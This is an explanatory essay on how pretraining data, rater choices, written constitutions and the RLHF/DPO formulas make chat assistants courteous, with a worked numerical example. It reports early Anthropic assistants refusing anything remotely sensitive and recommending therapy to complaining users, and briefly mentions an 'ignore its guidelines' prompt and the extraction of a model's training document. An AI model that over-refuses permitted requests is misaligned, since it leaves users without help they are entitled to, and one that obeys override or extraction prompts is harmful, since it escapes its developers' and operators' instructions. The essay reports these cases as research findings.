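# Why language models are polite: how human feedback shapes their conversational tone, and what a strange output reveals about its cause

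## From web text to chat assistant

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting what is likely to come next, one small piece at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that companies have trained further to answer people instead of merely continuing what they typed. These assistants thank users, apologize, soften their corrections and rarely return an insult. The text from which the underlying models learned has no such consistent tone, since it includes recipes, court judgments, love letters and a good deal of abuse.

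"Polite" and "well-adjusted" have narrower meanings here than in everyday use. Polite text shows courtesy, hedging ("you might try", "it may be that") and respect for the listener. Well-adjusted text is even-tempered, without hostility or despair. A text can have one trait without the other. A letter of resignation may be courteous but hopeless, and instructions for changing a fuse can be curt but even-tempered. Both words describe traits that readers can find in the text, much as linguists describe registers, the varieties of language used in particular situations. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) compared human and machine English by counting 67 features of vocabulary and grammar and grouping those that tend to occur together. For instance, many past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns mark a text as narrative.

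Neither word implies that a model feels kindly towards anybody, or feels anything. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, asked a small assistant model "Are you conscious?" 25 times and got 23 denials. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, the model claimed consciousness in 19 of 25 replies. Since an instruction can change the answers so easily, they are poor evidence of an inner state, and so is a cheerful or gloomy tone.

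### Predicting the next token

*From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains for lay readers how a language model produces text. Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 200,000. Given any stretch of text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After "The study found that", in Barolo's example, a model might give 8 per cent to "participants", 6 per cent to "women", 5 per cent to "men", and smaller shares to thousands of others. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, and it can produce a whole essay by repeating these steps.

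Training uses the same step, but with the answer known. Developers take a real document, hide everything after a given point, and compare the model's probabilities with the token that comes next. The penalty, called the loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. If the token was "participants", at 8 per cent, the loss is about 2.5 (with natural logarithms); at 50 per cent it would have been about 0.7. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The loss doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true or kind, so the model is trained to predict a sneer wherever one comes next in the document.

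Chance also affects the output. Barolo notes that each token in the far tail of the distribution is improbable, but there are so many of them that purely random draws pick one often enough to make text incoherent. Developers therefore usually adjust a setting called temperature, which at low values favours the probable tokens. Some randomness remains, so an odd sentence can be partly an accident.

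### What a base model does with an instruction

Researchers call a model at this stage a base model. It has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant, so it continues an instruction as if it were the opening of a document. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave an example reported by Kahn (2022) in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*. If someone asks GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it may well continue with a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, and then another about the big bang. Presumably such a request appears more often in a list of exercises than before an actual explanation for children. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which OpenAI presented a better-behaved successor called InstructGPT,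 traces the problem to the training objective: predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

When a base model seems to ignore an instruction, it is continuing the text it was given. Milička and colleagues cut human-written texts in two and gave models the first 500 words. Base models continued the text without any instruction. Assistant models tended to treat the passage as a task, answering questions in it, summarising it or rating it, so the researchers had to add an instruction to continue in the same manner and style.

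The tone of a base model's output depends on the text that precedes it. Given only the line "How do I get red wine out of a white carpet?", a base model might continue with another household question, such as "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?" It might also produce a forum post that recommends blotting, then a second post asking what sort of idiot buys a white carpet. An assistant would most likely offer brief sympathy and a short list of steps. If the same line came after ten posts in which two strangers insult each other, the base model's next post would most likely be another insult. If it came after several pages of a Victorian housekeeping manual, the base model's continuation might well be more courteous than the assistant's.

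### One register among many

A base model can be polite or rude depending on the text it is continuing, so post-training, meaning all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, does not simply suppress a natural rudeness. Web text includes flame wars, but it also includes manuals, encyclopaedia articles, customer-service pages and patient answers to beginners' questions, and a base model can continue any of these. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives a small piece of evidence in a footnote. Raters checked responses to prompts from OpenAI's own customers for output that denigrated a protected group or encouraged abuse, and found the rate "equally low" for GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Those prompts were mostly ordinary jobs such as drafting and brainstorming, which tend to produce civil text anyway, and a text can be rude without doing either of those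 things. Still, a model with a general tendency towards abuse should have shown it there.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the internal activity of the assistant versions of two models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponds to the default assistant character. The researchers then pushed the matching base models along that direction while those models completed sentences in which a speaker describes their own purpose and traits. The completions shifted towards helpful human types. The assistant character therefore seems to draw mainly on helpful, harmless people already in the training text, and to pick up other associations, such as being an AI, later.

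A model that can write in a register doesn't necessarily favour it, though. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) found that a preference for harmless over harmful tasks is small or near zero in base models and emerges through post-training, across several model families. These results suggest that post-training makes the courteous register the default but creates little of it. Before post-training, the model's register depended on the preceding text.

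### What goes into the training text

Base models learn from web text that has already been filtered. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI selected the text for a family of fully open models. The team built a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of more than 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text. Classifiers sorted web pages by topic and scored them for quality, and the team then dropped the poorest pages and repeated the best. One sample schedule drops the bottom 40 per cent of the data and includes the top 5 per cent seven times. The mix also leans heavily towards science and software. The team chose its proportions by predicted performance on tests of ability, so any effect on civility is a by-product.

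A filter can also target harm directly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, describes a 2021 filter by Ngo and colleagues, who wrote a set of trigger phrases and used a language model to calculate how likely each document was to be followed by those phrases. They removed the documents that made the phrases likely. Models trained on the remaining documents produced less harmful text but were slightly worse at predicting language. The paper also warns that efforts to reduce toxicity may make a model worse at handling text from under-represented groups, because of prejudicial correlations in the data. Filtering can reduce the amount of hostile language a model learns from, but it gives the model no reason to answer a question instead of adding a second one.

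The web has changed since GPT-3, because chatbots now write much of it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies much of the training text for language models. They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI?* found significant signs of AI authorship on only 9 per cent of English-language pages in June 2026. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports a study that put the share at about 35 per cent by mid-2025, but among newly published websites, which naturally have a higher share than the web as a whole. The gap between the first two figures is harder to explain.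 Pew counted the pages that a single detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues combined detectors and corrected for their errors. Neither figure gives the share in a training set, which could vary widely with the pages a developer chooses. In the Common Crawl sample, AI text appeared on 11.6 per cent of pages from the best-connected sites and 27.5 per cent from the least connected.

Developers also add assistant-style text on purpose. Many now insert a stage called mid-training between the main run and post-training, and the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that instructions and question-and-answer pairs are increasingly common there. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used a 100-billion-token mid-training mix that was about 6 per cent data from two instruction datasets and roughly another 8 per cent worked reasoning, most of it generated by other models.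 *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that making instruction data only about 1 per cent of the samples significantly reduces the instruction training a model needs afterwards.

A recent base model therefore no longer reliably shows how a model writes without influence from chatbots. Milička and colleagues preferred an older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, for this reason and likened it to "pre-nuclear steel", metal made before atomic testing. They list Llama among the models that nobody can rule out were trained on other models' output. The same doubt applies to the Llama half of the steering experiment above, because some of the helpful characters in that base model may have been learned from chatbot text.

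Šekrst's results suggest that exposure to chatbot text in pretraining has less effect than one might fear. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, an older training corpus, and occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer one that includes chatbot transcripts. In a set of example conversations for post-training, the rate is between about 2,400 and 2,900 per billion. Šekrst also sampled continuations from OLMo 2, a base model whose training text resembles Dolma. About 29 per cent mentioned an AI in the third person, though several of the prompts already included a chatbot. When the prompt was a plain question, only 0.8 per cent of replies were written in the voice of an AI. The results could be different for a large base model from 2026, because the model Šekrst tested had only about a billion parameters and Dolma dates from 2024, before the steepest part of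 the rise that Visokay and colleagues measured.

### The steps that make an assistant

Most developers turn a base model into an assistant in a similar order. They begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is more next-token training, this time on example conversations that the model learns to imitate. The set that Šekrst examined has about 0.65 billion tokens, compared with four trillion in the main run. Raters, people whom the developer pays or asks to judge replies, then compare several replies to the same prompt, and the record of their choices is the preference data. Developers use these data to train a reward model, a second model that scores any reply. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more probable. The process from comparison to adjustment is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers skip the separate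 reward model, and some have an AI system compare the replies using a list of written principles. Last, the operator, the person or company that deploys the model, writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that precede the conversation and that users don't usually see. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) explains that software gives the model these instructions and the entire conversation so far at every turn. Even a finished assistant therefore produces its reply by continuing a text.

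Two questions remain. The first is which of these steps, and whose choices within them, make assistants courteous and even-tempered by default. The second is what we can infer about the cause when an assistant writes something hostile or bizarre. Somebody may have told it to, perhaps as a joke on an audience. Training may also have left the trait in the model, or a long conversation may have drawn it out without anyone asking.

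## Who decides what a good reply sounds like

A rater who picks one reply over another relies on some idea of good conversation, either their own or one from their employer's instructions. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI and at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described their raters in enough detail for readers to trace how those ideas shaped two early assistants. The models were weak by present standards, and both companies have since changed how they train them.

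### OpenAI's forty contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how candidates were screened. Candidates flagged text that might arouse strong negative feelings and ranked several model replies to the same prompt, and the researchers compared these answers with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers marked from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers chose partly by feel, but with rough cut-offs of 75 per cent agreement and a mark of 6, so the people who passed already judged offence much as the researchers did.

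The raters first wrote demonstrations, the example replies used in supervised fine-tuning. The training set had about 13,000 prompts, most of which the raters wrote themselves, because the project needed plain instructions to start from and customers seldom sent GPT-3 any. For the prompts raters wrote, the demonstrations had a median length of 18 tokens, or roughly one sentence.

Their second job was to rank replies to the same prompt, four to nine at a time, from best to worst. OpenAI collected these rankings for about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers who had been trying out earlier versions. Ranking four replies yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the reward model had far more pairs to learn from than there were prompts. OpenAI used another 31,000 customer prompts, without human labels, for the reinforcement learning.

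Pairs of raters agreed on 72.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers, but didn't give them the screening test or use their work in training. They agreed on 77.3 per cent. Random choices would agree about half the time. The researchers call these rates quite high, and they probably are for such varied tasks, but two raters still disagreed about a quarter of the time. To save money, OpenAI assigned most comparisons to a single contractor each, so one person's taste decided the result.

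Still, raters outside the forty had broadly similar preferences. The trained raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, and the unscreened group favoured InstructGPT about as often. The researchers also split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and those of the left-out group with 69.6 per cent. Most of what a reward model learned was therefore common to the raters, although they all came from the same two suppliers.

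### The customer-assistant standard

Some of the model's courtesy probably came from the demonstrations, without anyone asking for it. People paid to write helpful replies to strangers tend to write as they would at work, in full sentences and without insults, and the model learns to do the same. The screening test made this more likely because it favoured people who had handled delicate prompts well.

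OpenAI also put courtesy into its written guidelines, which changed during the project. In the fullest published version, from the final evaluation, OpenAI defined a harmless reply partly as one that treats people with "kindness, respect and consideration" and avoids abusive, threatening or offensive language. For borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to ask themselves which reply they would rather receive "from a customer assistant who is trying to help you". Raters also ticked a box whenever a reply would be inappropriate for a customer assistant, and InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on that measure too.

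We expect a customer assistant to be patient with a silly question and to hide boredom or irritation, which we wouldn't necessarily expect from a friend or a newspaper editor. If OpenAI had asked the raters which reply a good teacher or a witty dinner guest would give, they might well have ranked the same replies in a different order.

While raters were producing the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed that order only for the final evaluation. The wording about kindness is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI judged the finished model than of the instructions raters saw earlier. The difference may have been small in practice, since the researchers trained the raters, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room throughout.

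One instruction to raters seems to have made InstructGPT hedge more than anyone wanted. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, listed factors such as the density of the ball, and only then suggested that the pumpkin might break. In the InstructGPT paper, the researchers suspect that this happened partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit the limits of one's knowledge. Raters may then have favoured hedged replies, which would have trained the reward model to score such replies highly. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but it fits the example well. Because hedging is part of politeness, an instruction about accuracy can make a model sound more polite.

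No set of instructions covers everything, so raters mostly decided for themselves whether a correction should begin with an apology, or how enthusiastic a reply to a cover letter request should be.

Customers also influenced the tone, because they wrote most of the prompts. OpenAI published some invented but realistic examples of these prompts. One sets up a conversation with an assistant that is "helpful, creative, clever, and very friendly". Another introduces Marv, a chatbot that answers reluctantly and sarcastically. Marv's answer to a question about pounds and kilograms begins "This again?" A courteous answer from Marv would be a bad one, because raters had to work out what the customer wanted and judge the replies by that. The training therefore rewarded courtesy unless the customer had asked for a different manner.

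The toxicity results are consistent with this. OpenAI used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings, some already toxic, for a model to complete. Human raters and an automatic toxicity scorer called Perspective scored completions of 1,729 openings. When both models were told to be polite and respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When the models were told to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's.

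The test is a limited measure of manners, because finishing somebody else's sentence isn't much like answering a question. The researchers also deliberately included more hostile openings than usual, which inflated the absolute rates of toxicity. The comparison between the three conditions is still informative. Training made the model follow requests for either a respectful or an abusive tone more closely, but did little to make it avoid abuse when no one mentioned tone. A version trained only on demonstrations was the least toxic, but raters liked its completions least and found that they fitted the openings badly. The researchers think it may have been producing very short or broken text.

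### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic gave its crowdworkers much less guidance and mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The researchers told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work.

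Most of the workers lived in the United States and came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks. The team found that roughly 20 of them had produced about 80 per cent of the data. It read samples of these workers' conversations and kept working with those who wrote well, because it expected interesting writers to be good judges too. It didn't select workers for agreeing with the researchers. When it later checked about 320 comparisons, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63 per cent, although the team suspected the sample was poor.

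Anthropic started this project with a model trained by context distillation, not on demonstrations written by crowdworkers. In context distillation, a model learns to behave as if a fixed text always came before the conversation. Here the text consisted of dialogues with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, so the model already had an assistant's manner when crowdworkers first talked to it.

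The team collected data on helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, a worker asked the model for help with any text-based task, saw two replies at each turn and chose the better one. For harmlessness, the worker tried to provoke the model, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery or coaxing it into toxic language, and chose the *more harmful* reply. The conversation continued from the chosen reply, so the helpful conversations tended to improve and the provocative ones to get worse. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 on helpfulness and only 2,000 on harmlessness.

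Reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other kind. This makes sense, because clear instructions for a robbery are helpful to the robber. Training on both kinds worked much better. Assistants trained this way helped with ordinary requests and politely refused harmful ones, while assistants trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke. Bai and colleagues also hired professional writers to write good replies, and crowdworkers preferred the final model's replies to the writers' about 57 per cent of the time. The team warns against reading much into that figure, since nobody in the test was trying to make the model fail.

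Earlier versions gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues blame the way they had collected the data. A model can score very well on provocative prompts by learning to recognise them and decline, which is easier than learning to be useful. And because workers had always picked the worse reply, the data contained few examples of a good answer to a hostile message. The team had hoped the model would act like a hostage negotiator, explaining what was wrong with a request and trying to talk the person out of it. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. The habit of recommending therapy came from many separate choices by crowdworkers, presumably none of whom had decided that a complaint calls for a therapist.

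OpenAI gave its raters detailed instructions and Anthropic gave its raters few, yet both ended up with courteous assistants. This suggests raters supply much of the courtesy themselves. The evidence is only modest, though, because both companies recruited English-speaking freelancers on similar websites, and Anthropic's model was imitating a well-behaved assistant before the rating began.

### Who the raters are, and where they disagree

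The people who made these judgements were not a cross-section of users. OpenAI sent its InstructGPT raters a voluntary survey, and 19 replied. About half described themselves as Southeast Asian. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest nationalities, at 22 per cent each, followed by Americans at 17 per cent. Roughly three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. With so few replies, each person accounts for about five percentage points.

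An earlier OpenAI project had rather different raters. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained models to write summaries, the company hired and trained its own raters, and those who answered a survey were more likely to be white and American. The typical rater at a single company therefore changed considerably within about two years. People from Manila, Dhaka and Ohio may disagree about how bluntly one can contradict a stranger, and over 96 per cent of the InstructGPT data was in English, which isn't everyone's first language.

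Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, studied whether such differences affect ratings. They recruited 1,484 people who matched the US population in sex, age and race, and collected 45,000 judgements on tasks that included rating how offensive and how polite a text was. They conclude that raters aren't interchangeable, because background and life experience contribute to how people label text. The study is good evidence that people perceive politeness differently. However, participants rated texts rather than choosing between a chatbot's replies, so the study doesn't show how much of that variation remains in a finished assistant.

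A simple calculation suggests that much of the disagreement between raters could get lost in training. If every pair of replies has a majority verdict, and each rater independently gives that verdict with the same probability, then 72.6 per cent agreement between two raters means that each gives the majority verdict about 84 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on thousands of such choices will mostly learn the majority verdict. The other 16 per cent will have little effect, whether it comes from tired raters or from people with a different idea of good manners. OpenAI's researchers suggest giving more weight to the members of a minority group when a text particularly affects that group, but they leave this for future work.

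The InstructGPT paper also describes influences other than the raters. OpenAI's researchers wrote the guidelines and ruled on edge cases, and customers' prompts determined what the model practised on. For most of the project, customers had to join a waiting list. OpenAI had filled the first places with its own employees, so the early users tended to come from its own circles. The raters couldn't see where a reply would eventually appear. The paper doesn't claim that any of these people are the right ones to decide what a good reply sounds like.

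### From raters to written principles

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and they leave the standard spread across thousands of separate choices, where nobody can read it or easily correct it. In December 2022 Anthropic presented Constitutional AI, a method in which researchers wrote down part of the standard as a short list of principles. The model drafted a reply to a provocative prompt, criticised the draft using one of the principles and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten replies. In a later stage an AI system judged which of two replies better fitted a principle. Those judgements replaced the crowdworkers' comparisons for harmlessness, but people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. One aim was to get an assistant that explained its objections instead of dodging the question, which the earlier data had failed to produce.

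Anthropic later adapted Constitutional AI, which began as a way to reduce harm, to shape a model's personality. It introduced this process, called character training, with the Claude 3 models in 2024. Researchers describe traits such as curiosity or open-mindedness. The model invents user messages to which a trait is relevant, writes several replies that reflect the trait, and ranks them by how well they fit it. The rankings serve as preference data, so no crowdworker has to compare the replies. People still choose the traits and check how each one affects the model's behaviour.

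The written standard has since become much longer. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its own values that wasn't in the system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had used the text in training, and in January 2026 Anthropic published the full document as Claude's constitution. It runs to over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for the same model.

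Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reports that the company is moving away from training Claude on a simple list of rules. The new document keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons, but most of the text gives reasons. In the accompanying announcement, *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic argues that thorough explanation makes training more likely to produce good values. Outsiders can't easily check this expectation.

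Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) approaches tone through character. Anthropic hopes that a model with a good character will speak decently without a rule for each case, whereas a 2022 guideline would have had a rater check a reply for offensive language. The document uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom", which Anthropic admits people normally reserve for humans, because the company expects a model trained on human text to reason with human concepts. Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude and wants all other guidance and training to be consistent with it. The company also warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the document, and some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit it.

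OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI has been more direct about tone. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier revision, summarises a part headed "Be approachable" that gives the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and explains how that style can change. Another part covers formatting and delivery. As with the Marv prompt, friendliness is a default that someone can replace. But this default asks for more than the old customer-assistant standard, because a clerk can be appropriate without being warm, and few customers expect empathy.

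### What people still decide in 2026

Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, both to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. At OpenAI in 2022, human raters largely did these two jobs by writing examples and comparing replies. With a constitution, a rater's own sense of a good answer no longer has to settle every comparison, and a company that dislikes its model's manner can revise a paragraph instead of briefing a team of contractors. People may still do some of the ranking, but Azar gives no figure for how much. Developers still have to ask users, or watch what they do, to learn whether they like the result.

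People also write the principles, and sometimes only a few people do. Askell wrote most of the constitution and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, though many other people at Anthropic and elsewhere contributed. InstructGPT's raters, by contrast, disagreed with one another about a quarter of the time, and some of that disagreement reached the training data. A document with one main author will probably be more consistent, but it draws on a narrower range of tastes. However, anyone can read the constitution and object to a passage, which was never possible with 33,000 sets of rankings.

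Askell and Carlsmith also credit several Claude models with contributions, and those models had already been through training that rewarded certain replies over others. Earlier training similarly influences any AI system that ranks replies. Even with a principle that calls for respect, the grader must decide which of two sentences is more respectful, relying on what it learned from human text and earlier rounds of feedback. Some preferences that contractors expressed years ago could therefore persist in models that no contractor has rated, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

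## How comparisons change the model

Developers turn the choices of contractors, crowdworkers and AI graders into a score, then use the score to change how likely the model is to give each reply. Each step uses a short formula. Together, the formulas predict how much more polite the model will become and how easily an instruction can undo the change.

### From choices to scores

Most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every reply has a hidden score, called its reward and written *r*, and that a rater's choice between replies A and B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

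P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50 per cent. A gap of ln 3, about 1.1, gives odds of three to one, or 75 per cent, and a gap of ln 9, about 2.2, gives 90 per cent. Adding ten points to every reply's reward changes no prediction, so a reward is meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other replies to the same prompt.

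*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how a reward model learns these scores. Developers often start with the model from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and add a final layer that outputs a single number. For each recorded comparison, the loss is −log of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. If the reward model scores the winner two points higher than the loser, that probability is 88 per cent and the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the winner two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training adjusts the scores much more.

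The formula uses disagreement between raters to estimate the size of the gap. It can't distinguish a group in which everybody leans slightly towards courtesy from one in which three-quarters insist on it and a quarter find it cloying, because both groups choose the courteous reply 75 per cent of the time.

### What the penalty does

Developers usually do the reinforcement learning with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the reward model scores replies that the language model has just written. If only the score mattered, the best strategy would be to give the single highest-scoring reply every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would happen even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly. They list cases in translation, summarisation and dialogue where training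 on reward made text less fluent and more repetitive.

Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The training objective is to maximise

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the reply, π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model, normally the one that SFT produced. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the replies that the model now gives. The ratio π/π_ref is how many times as probable a reply has become. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a reply that is four times as probable as before incurs a penalty of β × ln 4, or about 1.39β. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty also keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

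The best balance between reward and penalty has a simple form. If one reply were still worth more than another after the penalty, the model could gain by shifting a little probability towards it. At the optimum, then, *r* − β log(π/π_ref) must be equal for all replies to a prompt. Rearranging gives

π\*(*y*|*x*) ∝ π_ref(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Each new probability is the old one multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 100 per cent. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

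### One rude complaint

Suppose a customer writes that an app is garbage and so are the people who made it. The starting model answers courteously 20 per cent of the time, curtly 50 per cent and with hostility 30 per cent. Raters prefer a courteous reply to a curt one 75 per cent of the time, and a curt reply to a hostile one 90 per cent of the time. (All these figures are invented.)

Since only the differences between rewards matter, we can set the reward for hostility to 0. Curtness then has a reward of ln 9, and courtesy has a reward of ln 9 + ln 3 = ln 27. The formula implies that raters would choose courtesy over hostility about 96 per cent of the time, even if nobody ever compared the two.

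At β = 1 the multipliers are 27, 9 and 1. Multiplying the original shares by them gives 5.4, 4.5 and 0.3, and dividing each product by the total of 10.2 gives the new shares. Lowering β to 0.5 weakens the penalty for changing the model and squares the multipliers, to 729, 81 and 1.

| | Courteous | Curt | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| After training, β = 1 | 52.9% | 44.1% | 2.9% |
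| After training, β = 0.5 | 78.1% | 21.7% | 0.16% |
| Starting model, with an instruction to be hostile | 0.1% | 0.9% | 99% |
| After training, β = 0.5, with the same instruction | 29.8% | 29.8% | 40.4% |

At β = 1, curt replies become only slightly less common, even though they lose three out of four comparisons with courteous ones. They were the most common kind before training, and they gain from often beating hostile replies. A trained model can therefore remain rather curt even if no rater liked curt replies best.

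The bottom two rows add an instruction, such as an operator's system prompt asking for a furious landlord in a comedy sketch. Nearly all the starting model's replies are now hostile. Training still gives courteous replies a multiplier of 729, but they now start at only 0.1 per cent of the total, so the share of hostile replies after training rises from 0.16 per cent to about 40 per cent.

This kind of training changes the probabilities of replies the model can already give. It doesn't remove any of them, because the multiplier exp(*r*/β) can be tiny but never zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves in general that the optimum leaves some probability on every output that had some under the starting model. Multiplying zero also gives zero, so a reply that the starting model could never give would stay impossible, however much raters might have liked it.

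A probability above zero can still be negligible. At β = 0.25, the formula predicts that about three replies in a million would be hostile for the ordinary complaint, and only 0.17 per cent with the landlord instruction. How polite the model stays under an instruction depends on how much the instruction changes the starting shares and how strongly training favoured courtesy.

### The same target without a reward model

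Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which aims at the same optimum but needs no separate reward model. They rearranged the formula for the optimum to show that a reply's reward equals β times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has grown, plus a term that is the same for all replies to that prompt. The common term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so the Bradley–Terry formula can predict a rater's choice from the language model's probabilities. At β = 1 in the example above, the courteous share has grown by a factor of 2.65 and the curt share has shrunk to 0.88 of its original size. The ratio of these factors is three to one, which matches the raters' 75 per cent. DPO adjusts the model directly until these changes in probability fit the recorded choices, with most weight on the pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. In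 tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The example keeps the rewards the same when the instruction is added, but reward models score a reply together with its prompt. If raters mark down a courteous landlord, as OpenAI's would have marked down a courteous Marv, hostile replies earn more reward and the 40 per cent figure is too low. It is too high if raters refuse to reward abuse regardless of the prompt.

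The Bayesian account by Korbak and colleagues assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. Real runs stop after a limited number of steps, and every adjustment alters parameters that also affect replies to other prompts. A reply that the starting model gives once in a million attempts will hardly ever turn up during PPO, so the reward model will hardly ever score it. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of recorded comparisons, which provide no information about manners that don't appear in them. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain some regularities of real runs, such as the finding by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic that average reward grew roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence.

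Some developers drop the penalty, and the formula then no longer describes the target. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) note in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 has no such penalty. That stage rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, so it does little to shape tone directly.

### Which stage sets the tone

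π_ref is normally a model that has already been trained on demonstrations (SFT), which teach it to give one kind of reply, in an assistant's voice, instead of the base model's many possible continuations. The KL penalty then keeps the model close to π_ref while it learns from comparisons. On this argument, SFT may produce most of an assistant's tone, and comparisons only refine it.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, provide the most detailed support, although they measured opinions, not manners. They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and asked copies saved during training 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. SFT changed the answers quickly. One Llama model, trained on real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, became much more neutral on immigration,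 and nearly all of the change came in the first 9 per cent of the training steps. When the same model was trained on synthetic instructions instead, it became more supportive. Further training on two popular sets of preference data changed little, whether they used PPO, DPO or a third algorithm.

To find out why, Bhatia and colleagues made preference data in which the two replies took opposite sides. DPO strongly amplified a stance the model already favoured, but moved the model only partway towards a stance it seldom took. We would expect this from the optimum formula, because a small share can still be modest after being multiplied by a large number. PPO barely moved the stances even with this data, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty. When they lowered β, PPO changed the stances more. They also cite a 2026 post by Engels and others that reports a similar pattern for the safety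 behaviour of Google's Gemini.

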